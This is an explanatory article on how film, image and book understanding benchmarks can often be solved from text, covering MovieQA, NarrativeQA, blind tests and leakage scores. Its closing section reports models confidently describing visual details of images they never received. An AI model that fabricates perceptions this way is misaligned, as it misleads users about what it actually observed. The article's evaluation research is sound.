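# Benchmarks That Can Be Solved from Text, and How Designers Test Whether the Raw Input Is Needed

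## What it means for a test to need pictures, sound or full text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are named for a kind of understanding, such as understanding of films, photographs, recordings or whole novels. The material that such a test is meant to examine is its primary input, which may be video frames, a soundtrack, an image or the full text of a book. A system that never receives the primary input should do badly on the test, but often it does well. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks and found 35 on which programs given no frames either scored within five percentage points of a reference model that had the video, or beat it.

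### Benchmarks, items and chance

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric counts exact matches with the correct answer. Researchers can't observe the phenomenon directly, so they rely on the score. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, excluding those that need audio or video. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity.

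A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is one question with its answer and, in a multiple-choice test, its wrong options. Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) built *MovieQA* to test the understanding of film stories. It has 14,944 items about 408 films. Each item has one correct option and four wrong ones, which annotators took from other facts in the same part of the story or made up from common sense.

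Chance accuracy is the score expected from random guessing, which is one divided by the number of options. It is 20% for MovieQA and 50% for a yes/no test. A score of 55% is therefore 35 points above chance on MovieQA but only 5 points above chance on a yes/no test.

### How a model receives a film

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images or video frames. Language models process text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, so images must be converted into a compatible form. In the usual arrangement, described by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an encoder network turns the frames into numerical features, a connector converts the features into a sequence of tokens, and the language model processes these alongside the words of the question. Heavily compressing a video into fewer tokens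 saves memory and computation but can lose finer detail, such as brief events and small objects.

Google's Gemini models sample video coarsely. According to Google's documentation, they take one frame per second by default and use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on resolution, plus 32 tokens per second of sound. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Tapaswi and colleagues put an average film at about two hours and 198,000 frames, so a model that takes one frame per second gets 7,200 of them, or roughly one in 27. *OmniEncoder* (2026) describes coarse video with dense audio as the common design among models that take both.

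A model can receive sound and pictures in one sequence. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), each frame is followed by the audio that comes after it, cut into one-second pieces, with a written timestamp before every frame and every piece of audio. Long videos have to fit within a fixed limit on frames. The system sometimes keeps evenly spaced frames and sometimes only the earliest ones, in which case the model receives no pictures from the ending. Song and colleagues usually gave their reference model 32 frames per video, which for a two-hour film would be one frame every three minutes and 45 seconds if evenly spaced.

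### Text stand-ins

A text stand-in is text that replaces the primary input. A person or program has usually perceived the original already, so the reader doesn't have to do that work. How much work this saves depends on the kind of text. The lengths below are average word counts for the films in MovieQA, calculated by multiplying sentences per film by words per sentence, using figures from Tapaswi and colleagues.

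| Text stand-in | Work already done for the reader | What drops out | Words per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles or a plain transcript | Recognising the speech | Tone of voice and silent action; in MovieQA's subtitles, also who is speaking | about 9,700 |
| Caption of an image or frame | Recognising objects, people and actions | Details that the captioner passed over | no figure |
| Audio description for blind viewers | Recognising what is on screen and choosing what a listener needs | The dialogue, which the listener hears separately | about 5,900 |
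| Script | Setting out speech, speakers and scenes | Whatever the director changed | about 23,900 |
| Synopsis | Choosing the events that matter, linking causes, naming motives | Most visual detail | about 700 |

The synopsis is the shortest of these texts and contains the most interpretation. A viewer of the film has to work out which of almost 2,000 shots matter and why a character acted, but the synopsis writer has already done this. The rules for a good synopsis in *CineSubBench* (2026), which tests film understanding from subtitles, make this explicit. A synopsis should include the characters' goals or conflicts and must show causal links between events.

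Captions tend to describe an image superficially and lose some of its information. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures this loss by giving a text-only model captions in place of 657 images and asking it 33,027 questions about them. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 stored records that held enough to answer a question and replaced their images with machine-written captions. Depending on the captioning model, 60.8% or 67.3% of the records still held enough. In one case, the captions mentioned a whiteboard but not the crossed-out dates on it, which were needed to answer the question. Whether a caption can fully replace an image therefore depends on the question.

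The primary input may itself be text. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, built a test on whole books and film scripts. In the training portion, these average about 62,500 tokens, while their summaries average 659. One question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar, but a reader of the script has to infer this from a scene with a buggy, a man making faces at a baby, and a compliment to "Ms. Barrett" on her good-looking kid. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports competitive results on NarrativeQA from a question-answering model that received machine-written summaries instead of the full works.

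### One scene, three questions

In this invented scene, Ines comes into a kitchen where her brother Tomas is waiting for the kettle. He asks whether she has posted the letter to their father. After a pause she says, "This morning, on my way to the station." As she speaks, she pushes a sealed envelope with their father's name on it deeper into her coat pocket. The kettle whistles, and Tomas takes it off the stove.

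The question *Where is the letter while Ines is talking?* needs the picture. Somebody with only the subtitles would wrongly suppose that the letter is in the post.

A reader can answer the question "When does Ines say she posted the letter?" from the film's dialogue alone, and more easily than a viewer who watched the film with the sound off.

Whether an item needs its primary input can depend on the wrong options as much as on the question. Suppose the question about a film scene is "What does Tomas do when the kettle whistles?" and the correct answer is that he takes it off the stove. If the wrong options are that he paints it, posts it, buries it or sings to it, anyone who knows what a kettle is can answer without seeing the scene. If the wrong options are that he lets it whistle, asks Ines to see to it or leaves the room, answering requires the film.

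Whether a question needs the raw input also depends on what other text is available. A synopsis of this scene might say, "Afraid of how their father will reply, Ines lies to Tomas about the letter and keeps it hidden in her coat." Anyone who reads that sentence can answer the question about where the letter is. They can also answer *Why does Ines lie?*, which sounds like the deepest question one could ask about the scene. The pause before her answer, which a listener might take as a sign that she is lying, is in neither the subtitles nor the synopsis.

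### From a score to an ability

Song and colleagues call a benchmark score a certificate of a capability. The reasoning is that answering the items requires the ability, so a model that answers most of them has it. This reasoning fails if the benchmark has a shortcut, which is any way to reach the right answer without using the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Systems with and without the ability can then get the same score. *GridVQA-X* (2026) retells the standard example of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but got the right answers by responding to subtle cues from the people watching.

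*Chimera* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about diagrams, distinguishes two language-based shortcuts. In one, the model recalls a fact or uses common sense instead of the diagram, as it could with the kettle question. In the other, which the paper names after the horse, the model picks up surface patterns in the wording of the question or the options. Another possible shortcut is data leakage, where the model's training data included the test items or text about the works they cover. A model trained on plot summaries and reviews of a famous film may answer questions about it without being given the film.

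A blind test looks for such routes by giving the model the question and options but not the primary input. The score from that run is the blind accuracy. The score with everything the benchmark provides is the full-input accuracy, and the input gap is the difference between the two for the same model on the same items. With made-up figures for a five-option film test:

input gap = full-input accuracy − blind accuracy = 70% − 55% = 15 percentage points

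Chance accuracy here is 20%, so the model scores 50 points above chance with the film and 35 points above chance without it. Song and colleagues use a similar but stricter measure, which takes the blind score from the stronger of two blind models, even if that isn't the model that was given the video.

A small gap between accuracy with and without the raw input can mean that the text gives away the answer, that the item is too hard for the models, or that its answer key is wrong. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar, a 1,500-item image benchmark whose designers had already filtered out items that models could solve without the image. On 303 items, the three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 of these items,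 while on 164 all three were wrong both times. In video, coarse sampling can also produce a small gap, since a model gains nothing from an event that fell between two sampled frames.

### Three claims that a score can seem to support

People who cite a high score on a film or image benchmark may mean that the benchmark can't be solved without the film or images, that a particular model used them, or that the model has the tested ability in general. Each claim needs different evidence.

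To say that a benchmark needs its primary input is to make a claim about its items, and one way to check that claim is to ask people. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, collected human labels for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, recording whether a person could solve each item from the picture alone, from the text alone, from either, or only from both together. Testing models is a less direct check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about numbered points on a graph of a nerve impulse, which plainly requires the graph. A model that reads charts badly may fail both with and without the graph because of its own weakness, whether or not the question requires the graph.

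To say that a model used the input is to make a claim about what happened in a particular run. Zhang and colleagues' other example is a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The photograph contains the answer, but "gray" is the likely answer anyway, so a correct response doesn't show that the model used the photograph. Researchers test for this with an ablation, an experiment that removes, degrades or swaps one part of the input and measures the change in score. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) ran an ablation on a program that estimates how hard exam questions are. A blank image raised the program's error from 0.497 to 0.945, and an image from a different question raised it to 0.964, so the program was using its images. However, those images also showed printed text and layout, and the experiment could not separate the effect of these from the effect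 of the picture.

Newer systems make this claim harder to take for granted. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announced an optional mode in which the model chooses what to load from a video: frames, audio or transcript. In that mode, a model given a whole film may answer a benchmark question from the transcript alone. According to Google's documentation, the model's response includes the loading steps, so an evaluator can at least see that the model tried to retrieve something.

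If items are impossible to solve without the picture, a model that solves many of them must have used the picture, which is why designers put so much effort into the items. But a model can also make good use of a picture that the question did not require, so its use of the picture does not show that the item needed one. Nor does a high score without pictures show that a model ignores them when it has them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), who tested leading models without the images in *Mirage*, say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. They argue that current evaluations often do not show whether a model has used them.

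A good score on one set of items does not show that a model has the ability in general. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and that the sample can be unrepresentative. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. A test's format can also affect the score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found cases in which tests with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more with each other than with tests labeled as measuring the same ability.

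Wu and colleagues rank four kinds of evidence for video understanding by strength. The weakest is correct answers about clips. The second is answers shown to depend on the video after controlling for shortcuts, and the third is evidence that a model keeps track of the scene when things pass out of view. The strongest is evidence that what the model took from the video improves a decision, for instance in driving.

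## Questions written from plot synopses

Some tests of film and book understanding use questions written from a summary. The question writers never watch the film or read the book, and the designers later match the questions to it. MovieQA (2015) and NarrativeQA (2017) are two early examples. Both also let systems answer from the summaries, so their results show how much a summary helps.

### From plot paragraph to film clip

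Tapaswi and colleagues took a plot synopsis from Wikipedia for each film. Annotators picked a film from a list and saw its synopsis one paragraph at a time. They could write any number of questions of any kind about each paragraph, but had to supply the correct answers. They also marked the smallest set of sentences needed to ask and answer each question.

In a second round, annotators saw the paragraph and a question but not the answer. They answered the question themselves, wrote the incorrect answer choices, and could reword the question if it was faulty.

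The last step was to link the questions to the films. For 140 of the 408 films, in-house annotators marked where in the video the events of each synopsis sentence begin and end, which took about two hours per film. Each question was already matched to sentences in the synopsis, so these marks linked 6,462 questions to video clips, which average about 200 seconds.

Question writers were instructed to include enough context in each question that a person who had watched the film could answer it without the synopsis. This rule makes the film sufficient for answering but not necessary, because the marked sentences are also sufficient.

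### Reasons for starting from a summary

Designers wrote questions from plot synopses partly because the full works were difficult and expensive to give to annotators. Tapaswi and colleagues had this problem with videos, and Kočiský and colleagues, who built NarrativeQA, had it with books and film scripts. An annotator can read a summary in a few minutes, but a full story is nearly a hundred times as long.

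The other reason was that people who write questions with the full text open tend to ask about the page in front of them. Kočiský and colleagues withheld the full stories so that annotators would ask about events and relationships that span the whole work. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) describes why such questions are hard to get in other ways. Good questions about a whole story usually require workers who have read and understood all of it, so most question-answering tests use short stories or passages. The survey names NarrativeQA as the only exception.

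*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a newer test, gives an idea of how long it takes to use annotators who know the full work instead of a synopsis. Its four annotators had already read the books several times, but each item still took about ten minutes, or more than 130 hours for 795 items. At that rate, MovieQA's 14,944 items would have taken about 2,500 hours, not counting the time to watch the films.

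### MovieQA's first results

Tapaswi and colleagues tested two main kinds of program. The first, a matcher, looks for the part of a text most similar to both the question and one of the options. Its strongest version combines three ways of turning sentences into numbers. The second, a memory network, weights every sentence of the story by its similarity to the question and compares the weighted combination with each option. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

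| Input | Matcher | Memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Plot synopsis | 56.7% | 40.6% |
| Script | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| Subtitles | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| Audio description | 24.8% | 33.0% |
| Video | 21.6% | 23.1% |
| Video and subtitles | 21.9% | 34.2% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because scripts existed for only 199 films and audio description for only 60. The matcher's two video rows also come from a simpler version of the matcher, which scored 22.3% on subtitles alone.

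The matcher did about twice as well with the synopsis as with any other input. Tapaswi and colleagues attribute this to the questions being written from the plots, with annotators often reusing the plots' words. Results from their simpler matchers support this explanation. With the plots, a matcher that compared texts by their distinctive words scored 47.6%, while one that used a general representation of sentence meaning, which tends to blur names and places, scored 31.0%. The memory network, which depends less on finding one matching passage, did slightly better with scripts than with plots.

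The video scores are weak evidence of whether the questions need the film, because programs in 2015 could extract so little from footage that they would have scored near chance on almost any question about a story. Adding video to the subtitles lowered the memory network's score from 38.0% to 34.2%, which means the video features were mostly noise.

Tapaswi and colleagues also asked people to guess. Ten online workers answered each of 200 questions without seeing the story in any form, with a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and got 27.6% right. Some questions gave away the film, for example by naming Darth Vader, and the workers might have seen that film. On the 135 questions without such giveaways, accuracy was 24.7%. Always choosing the longest option did about as well, at 25.3% on the validation questions. MovieQA was therefore hard to guess for people who didn't know the story,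 but this test didn't measure how well someone could do after reading about it.

### What a synopsis does for its reader

MovieQA includes a question about how the lawyer Kevin in *The Devil's Advocate* secures a not guilty verdict for his client Gettys. The correct option is that he destroys the victim's credibility during a harsh cross-examination. A viewer has to recognise the people in the courtroom, follow the questioning, notice that the witness is losing the jury's trust, wait for the verdict, and decide that the cross-examination brought it about. A reader of the synopsis only has to find the single sentence stating that Kevin destroyed the victim's credibility through a harsh cross-examination and so secured the verdict.

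The synopsis writer has already picked out the event and linked it to its result. The question writer then reused the synopsis's wording, which makes the matching sentence easy to find.

A synopsis also places distant events close together. NarrativeQA includes a question about which fatal injury Jacob suffers in *Jacob's Ladder*. In the script, an attacker stabs him in the stomach with a bayonet early on, and a doctor says "He's gone" only at the end. A reader of the script has to connect the two scenes. In the summary, they are at most a few hundred words apart, and the reader learns directly that doctors declare Jacob dead.

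Sometimes the synopsis gives an answer that a reader of the full text would have to work out. In the novel *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, the narrator says that he lived his first 29 years between 1898 and 1927 and the other 52 "since 2419", with a long sleep in between. The question is what year he woke up, and the synopsis gives the year as 2419.

An annotator who has only the synopsis can't ask about a glance, a costume or a tone of voice unless the synopsis mentions it. Each resulting question can therefore be answered from at least one text, the synopsis itself, without the video.

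### Answering MovieQA from word neighbours

A program can benefit from a synopsis without having access to it during the test. Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, built a very simple system around word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300. The training method, word2vec, adjusts the numbers so that words that appear near each other in the training text end up with similar lists. Jasani and colleagues trained their embeddings only on the plot synopses of the films in MovieQA, including those in the test portion. The rules allowed this, and the embeddings that came with the benchmark also covered those plots.

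To answer a question, the system averages the numbers that represent its words and does the same for each option. It then applies one adjustment learned from MovieQA's training questions and picks the option most similar to the question. It receives no video, subtitles, script or synopsis.

Jasani and colleagues scored 46.98% on the official leaderboard for answering from video and subtitles. The best published system, which did use the film, scored 41.41%, and an anonymous entry scored 45.31%. Jasani and colleagues' system also came first in the categories for subtitles, scripts and audio description, but not in the category in which systems read the synopsis, where the best score was about 85%.

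The system correctly answered a question about where a plane makes an emergency landing on the way to Las Vegas. The options were five American towns. Only Casper, Wyoming, appears in the synopsis, close to the words about the landing, so its numbers are the closest to the question's. The same method led the system to wrongly choose "Fall" when asked where a scene set "106 winters after the Fall" takes place.

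Jasani and colleagues describe the weakness in MovieQA as a language bias, but their own comparisons point more specifically to data leakage. On the validation questions, embeddings trained on news articles gave 20.3%, which is chance, and embeddings trained on the plots of other MovieQA films gave 19.3%. When the training text included the plots of the validation films, accuracy rose to 49.9%. Embeddings trained on the films' subtitles gave only 26.4%. The wording of the questions and options alone therefore gave this system almost no help. It needed to have processed the synopses of those particular films. A large language model trained on text about most famous films may need only a film's title to answer questions about it.

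They also put their plot-based embeddings into an existing system that could use the film, and the film added almost nothing. The system scored 50.0% with only the question and options, 50.7% with video added, and 48.9% with video and subtitles added.

For contrast, Jasani and colleagues also examined TVQA, a benchmark based on six television series. Its question writers watched the clips and read the subtitles. A model given only the questions and options answered about 40% correctly, whether its embeddings came from Wikipedia, TVQA's subtitles or random numbers. They conclude that TVQA controls better for the biases found in MovieQA.

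That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had no synopses for the TVQA episodes and trained on subtitles instead, which had not produced high scores on MovieQA either. The experiment that showed MovieQA could be solved from text was therefore never really repeated on TVQA. The 40% score is also twice what guessing would give on a test with five options. Having the question writers watch the clips prevents them from copying from a synopsis, but it evidently leaves other ways to answer from text.

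### NarrativeQA with summaries and with full stories

NarrativeQA's annotators wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia summaries, imagining that they were testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. The annotation website stopped them from copying text. They produced 46,765 questions on 1,567 stories.

The answers are free text, so scoring requires a comparison with an answer written by a person. One of the measures is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, then in the evenly weighted form:

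precision = L ÷ number of words in the model's answer

recall = L ÷ number of words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is usually multiplied by 100. If the reference answer is "her son" and a model answers "Oscar is her son", then L is 2, precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and the score is about 67. The answer "Dana is his mother" is also correct but scores zero, because it shares no words with the reference.

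Kočiský and colleagues tested a span predictor, a model that answers by selecting a continuous stretch of text. It scored 36.30 with the summaries and 6.22 with the full stories. The best model on full stories scored 14.03. A model that received only the question, and had learned what answers to such questions tend to look like, scored 13.15, higher than the span predictor scored with the full stories. The human score was 57.02, calculated by comparing two annotators' answers to the same question. Both annotators had read the summary, so there is no human score for the full stories.

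### Why the scores fell

The fall from 36.30 to 6.22 does not isolate the difference between reading a summary and understanding a book, because at least four things changed at once.

The first was length, because neural networks of the time could not process a whole story at once. Kočiský and colleagues cut each story into 200-word pieces and gave the model between one and 20 of them, which is at most about 7% of an average story.

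A program had to retrieve the pieces by comparing them with the question, which was difficult because passages from the same story resemble each other and the main characters' names appear throughout. The best full-story model scored 11.94 with one piece, 14.03 with ten and 14.02 with 20. Going from ten pieces to 20 didn't help, but it is unclear from these scores whether the right passage was still missing or the model had it and couldn't use it.

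Shared wording is easier to measure. Kočiský and colleagues ran a program that was given the correct answer and picked the stretch of text that best matched it, so its score didn't depend on understanding or retrieval. It scored 59.92 on summaries and 49.94 on full stories, a drop of about ten points that occurred because the stories don't contain the answers in the same words. The real loss of shared wording is probably larger, because a long text offers many more chances for an accidental match. Of the answers, 44% appear word for word in the summaries, compared with 30% in the stories. Kočiský and colleagues also suspect that the span predictor did so badly because the stories share so little vocabulary and grammar with questions written from summaries.

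The remaining factor is interpretation, such as working out that a baby in a buggy is Dana's son. The test was meant to measure this, but none of the scores isolates it. A cleaner experiment would have a person choose the relevant passage from the original, then compare a model's answers from that passage with its answers from the matching sentence in the summary. That would remove length and retrieval from the comparison. Kočiský and colleagues printed a few such pairs as illustrations but did not give them to the models.

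### Reading whole novels in 2025 and 2026

All these scores are out of date, because they come from small models trained for one task, while a current language model can process an entire novel. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about four times the length of a NarrativeQA story.

Du and colleagues also based their questions on synopses, but they did so deliberately and withheld the synopses from the models under test, which received only the novel. To produce the questions and answers, they gave a language model a section of the novel's Wikipedia page (or its equivalent on the Chinese site Baidu Baike) and related passages from the book. The synopsis helped that model write questions about the whole plot.

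By 2025, models benefited from having the whole book, whereas in 2017 its length alone was enough to make models fail. On novels that fit within a model's input limit, models scored 10.9 points higher on average with the full text than with three retrieved passages, and 4.4 points higher than when they could search the book repeatedly. The strongest models, which accept about a million tokens, all scored higher with the full text than the best search-based result of 64.8%.

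The models' memory of the books had become the larger problem. Du and colleagues started with 11,584 questions and asked four leading models to answer them without the books. They dropped every question that any of the four got right, which accounts for most of the reduction to a final 1,124. On the remaining questions, the best score without the book was 11.7%. This filtering partly explains the gap of more than 50 points between scores with and without the book, but the full-text scores still show that the models could find and use the answers in the novels.

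Yu and colleagues argue that a good test of long texts should depend on details that a summary would leave out. For their benchmark, PRELUDE, they had language models invent short backstories for characters in 13 books, and annotators judged whether each one was consistent with the book. One backstory for Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, has him secretly studying an Indian medical text and becoming an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it, partly because Faria never shows any medical knowledge in the novel. A synopsis isn't enough to confirm that he never does, because it leaves out much of the book. According to Yu and colleagues, 88% of the items need evidence from more than one part of the story.

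The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 score of 65.1, while people reached 81.7 on a subset. F1 combines the share of cases a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemini received no text from the book and relied on what it remembered from training. With retrieved passages, its score fell to 60.7, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. These results compare people with models working from memory or excerpts, so they don't show how well a model would do if given the whole book.

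*Attention Flows* (2026) uses summaries as evidence of how models read novels. It compares which parts of a book people and models draw on by linking each sentence of their summaries to the chapters it refers to. Many models had trouble with the linking itself. The paper distinguishes comprehension from retrieval, because a model can find the right passage in a long text and still fail to connect it with the rest.

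### Recap videos and scripts as the new synopses

Designers of film tests still start from text, but the texts are now longer and more detailed, and language models write the questions. Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) built *MovieRecapsQA* from YouTube recap videos of 60 films, in which a narrator retells the film in about ten minutes over clips from it. They transcribed the narration, and GPT-4.1 then split it into single facts, wrote questions and answers from the facts, and made the questions vaguer by removing names and details. Each of the 8,231 questions comes with the matching piece of the recap, the matching part of the film and its subtitles.

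A recap covers a film almost scene by scene, so it contains far more detail than a Wikipedia synopsis. The narration also comes with pictures, which makes it easier to match questions to footage. But every question is still about something the narrator noticed while watching and then described.

In the main test, models received a silent clip from the recap, averaging about 73 seconds, and the film's subtitles for the same events. They answered in their own words, and another language model rated how factual each answer was, from 0 to 5. The scores below are for the 1,774 questions that a language model had labeled as needing the picture.

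| Model | Picture and subtitles | Subtitles only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.17 | 3.93 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.65 | 3.77 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4o | 3.43 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.49 |

Three of these models gave more factual answers without the picture, even on questions that were supposed to depend on it. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the picture distracts these models and that their strength is in language. But the last column shows that GPT-4o and Gemini also improved slightly without the subtitles, so part of the difficulty may be combining picture and subtitles. Qwen2.5-VL did best with the picture alone.

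The scoring may also have favored answers based on the subtitles. The rating model was given both the facts from the narration and the subtitles, and was told to accept a claim that either one supported. An answer that repeats the dialogue can earn a good factuality score without containing the visual detail the question asks for. Relevance ratings also rose without the picture, which suggests that the answers were not just stray dialogue. But people who had both the recap and the subtitles averaged 3.84 on a sample of these questions, about the same as the three models that had only subtitles, which is hard to explain if the questions need the picture and the ratings are sound.

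Tan, Luo and colleagues (2025) built *ALLVB* on a much larger scale, with 1,376 films averaging nearly two hours and 252,420 multiple-choice questions. They judged it too hard to describe such long videos to a language model, so they gave GPT-4o the film scripts. GPT-4o divided each script into plots and then into sub-plots, about 12 per film. It used templates to write 14 questions for each sub-plot, about things such as actions, events and emotions, and wrote another 11 about the whole script. Only ten questions per film came from actual frames, so about 95% of the average film's 183 questions started from text. Reviewers later took the question types most likely to contain errors, such as those on colors, counts and actions, and corrected them against the films.

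Each tested model received 16 frames, about one for every seven minutes of film, and the subtitles for those frames. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 75.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 68.0% with 16 frames and 68.5% with 64. Tan and colleagues say the gain was small because 64 frames still miss most of a film and models do not make full use of what they get. The models may also have answered many of the questions without using the frames at all. The main comparison gave every model frames and subtitles together, so it can't separate these explanations.

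Claude did worst on the ten questions written from frames, getting 42.5% right, compared with 68% to 93% on the types written from scripts. This fits the idea that questions written from text are easier to answer without seeing much of the film. But each question written from frames is about a particular moment, which the 16 frames would usually have missed.

The test procedure may have given the commercial models the equivalent of a synopsis. To identify the scene being asked about, GPT-4o began each sub-plot question with a description of it. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o received all the questions about a film in one batch, so their input included well over a hundred short scene descriptions from that film. The open models received the questions one at a time.

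## Asking the question with the video or image withheld

A blind test asks a model the benchmark's questions without the video or image. It needs no new questions or annotators, and designers of image benchmarks have used it since the mid-2010s. The result depends on several choices the evaluator makes, including whether to tell the model that the image is missing.

### Steps of a blind test

1. The evaluator runs the model on every item with the image and records the full-input accuracy.
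2. The evaluator removes the image and runs the same model on the same items, with the same questions, options and settings.
3. The prompt either stays as it was, so that it still refers to an image, or tells the model that the image is missing.
4. The evaluator scores the answers by the same rules as before and decides how to count refusals.
5. The evaluator subtracts chance accuracy from both scores before comparing them.

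*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish-language benchmark, uses the simplest version of this test, removing only the image. It also includes a run that keeps the image and the options but removes the question, because models can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question.

Some researchers give the model a blank image instead of no image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues compared the two on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026). The model solved 17.5% of a set of geometry problems with the real diagrams, 9.0% with a plain gray image and 6.8% with no image.

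Refusals can change a blind score a lot. Evaluators commonly count them as wrong, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Suppose a model refuses 40% of a set of five-option questions and gets 50% of the others right. Its blind accuracy on the full set is 30% if refusals count as wrong, and 38% if the evaluator replaces each refusal with a random guess. A low blind score can therefore mean that the questions are hard to guess or just that the model refused to answer many of them.

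Ye and colleagues calculate chance accuracy from the number of options and set it to zero for questions with free-form answers. This estimate can be too low for yes/no tests with an uneven answer key. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time, a program that always answers "yes" scores 70%. One text-only model in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) came close to this, answering "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Another text-only model in that study had a balanced accuracy of 53.0% on the questions that needed the image.

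### Film questions answered from the title

In *Long Story Short*, Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a film's title and a question about it. One prompt was "In 'Titanic', what happened to the Heart of the Ocean?" Some of the questions came from MovieQA, whose annotators had worked from Wikipedia synopses. The others came from SF20K-Test, a new benchmark of 979 questions on 95 amateur short films from YouTube and Vimeo. Ten annotators wrote these questions after watching the films, which average 12.7 minutes.

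The models answered in their own words, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Without options to choose from, random guessing scores almost nothing (0.4% on SF20K-Test), so the 20% chance score of the original MovieQA doesn't apply here.

On MovieQA, accuracy from the title alone ranged from 10.2% for the weakest model to 79.2% for the strongest. On the amateur films, it ranged from 9.4% to 24.0%. GPT-5, one of the models tested, scored 56.2% on the amateur films when it had frames and subtitles, so at least 32 points of that score came from the films.

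However, the two sets of questions differ in their source as well as in the fame of their films. MovieQA's questions follow the wording of synopses that are probably in the models' training data, while the SF20K-Test questions come from people who had watched the films. A comparison by release date separates these explanations better. Ghermi and colleagues took the 50 most popular films of each year on the film database IMDb, generated new questions from IMDb's synopses, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the questions and the film titles. Both models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly for films from before 2021, and did notably worse on films that came out after their training data ended. Most of the exceptions were films based on an older work, such as *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*. All the films were popular and all the questions came from synopses, so the drop is good evidence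 that the models had been recalling text about the films. The models can't have memorized the questions, which were new, so knowing the plot was enough.

Character names can also identify a film, so removing the title from a blind test isn't enough if the questions still mention a character like Harry Potter. GPT-4 scored 71.3% on MovieQA questions with the title, 53.9% without it, and 31.4% when placeholders also replaced the characters' names. On the amateur films, the three scores were 18.3%, 17.1% and 15.9%.

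In another experiment, Ghermi and colleagues supplied wrong titles. With the correct title, the model scored 57.0% on MovieQA questions, and without a title it scored 36.3%. The title of a random amateur film reduced this slightly to 32.0%, but the title of a random commercial film reduced it to 20.3%. The likely reason is that a famous title made the model recall the plot of the wrong film. (The scores with the correct title differ between the two experiments, so the comparisons only hold within each one.)

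### The leakage score

Ghermi and colleagues turn the title-only results into a leakage score. They plot each model's title-only accuracy against its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, and fit a straight line. The leakage score is the slope of the line:

leakage score = increase in title-only accuracy ÷ increase in MMLU-Pro score

| Benchmark | Leakage score |
|---|---|
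| MovieQA | 1.065 |
| TVQA | 0.550 |
| InfiniBench | 0.423 |
| CinePile | 0.370 |
| SF20K-Test | 0.174 |

The line predicts that a model scoring 30 points higher than another on MMLU-Pro will score about 32 points higher on MovieQA from titles alone, but only about five points higher on SF20K-Test. TVQA has the second-highest score, although it had seemed well controlled when Jasani and colleagues tested it with simple word embeddings in 2019.

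The slope shows how fast blind accuracy grows as models improve, which helps predict how well future models will do without the video. But it doesn't measure the amount of leakage. If every model knew the plots perfectly, the line would be flat and the leakage score would be zero. Models with more knowledge may also be better at working out an answer from the wording of a question, so the slope probably reflects some skilled guessing as well as recall. The 0.174 for amateur films, which have little written about them, gives a rough idea of how much guessing contributes.

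### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories including X-rays, license plates and birds, and sent them to models without the images or any further instructions. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes visual details that don't exist and expresses no doubt.

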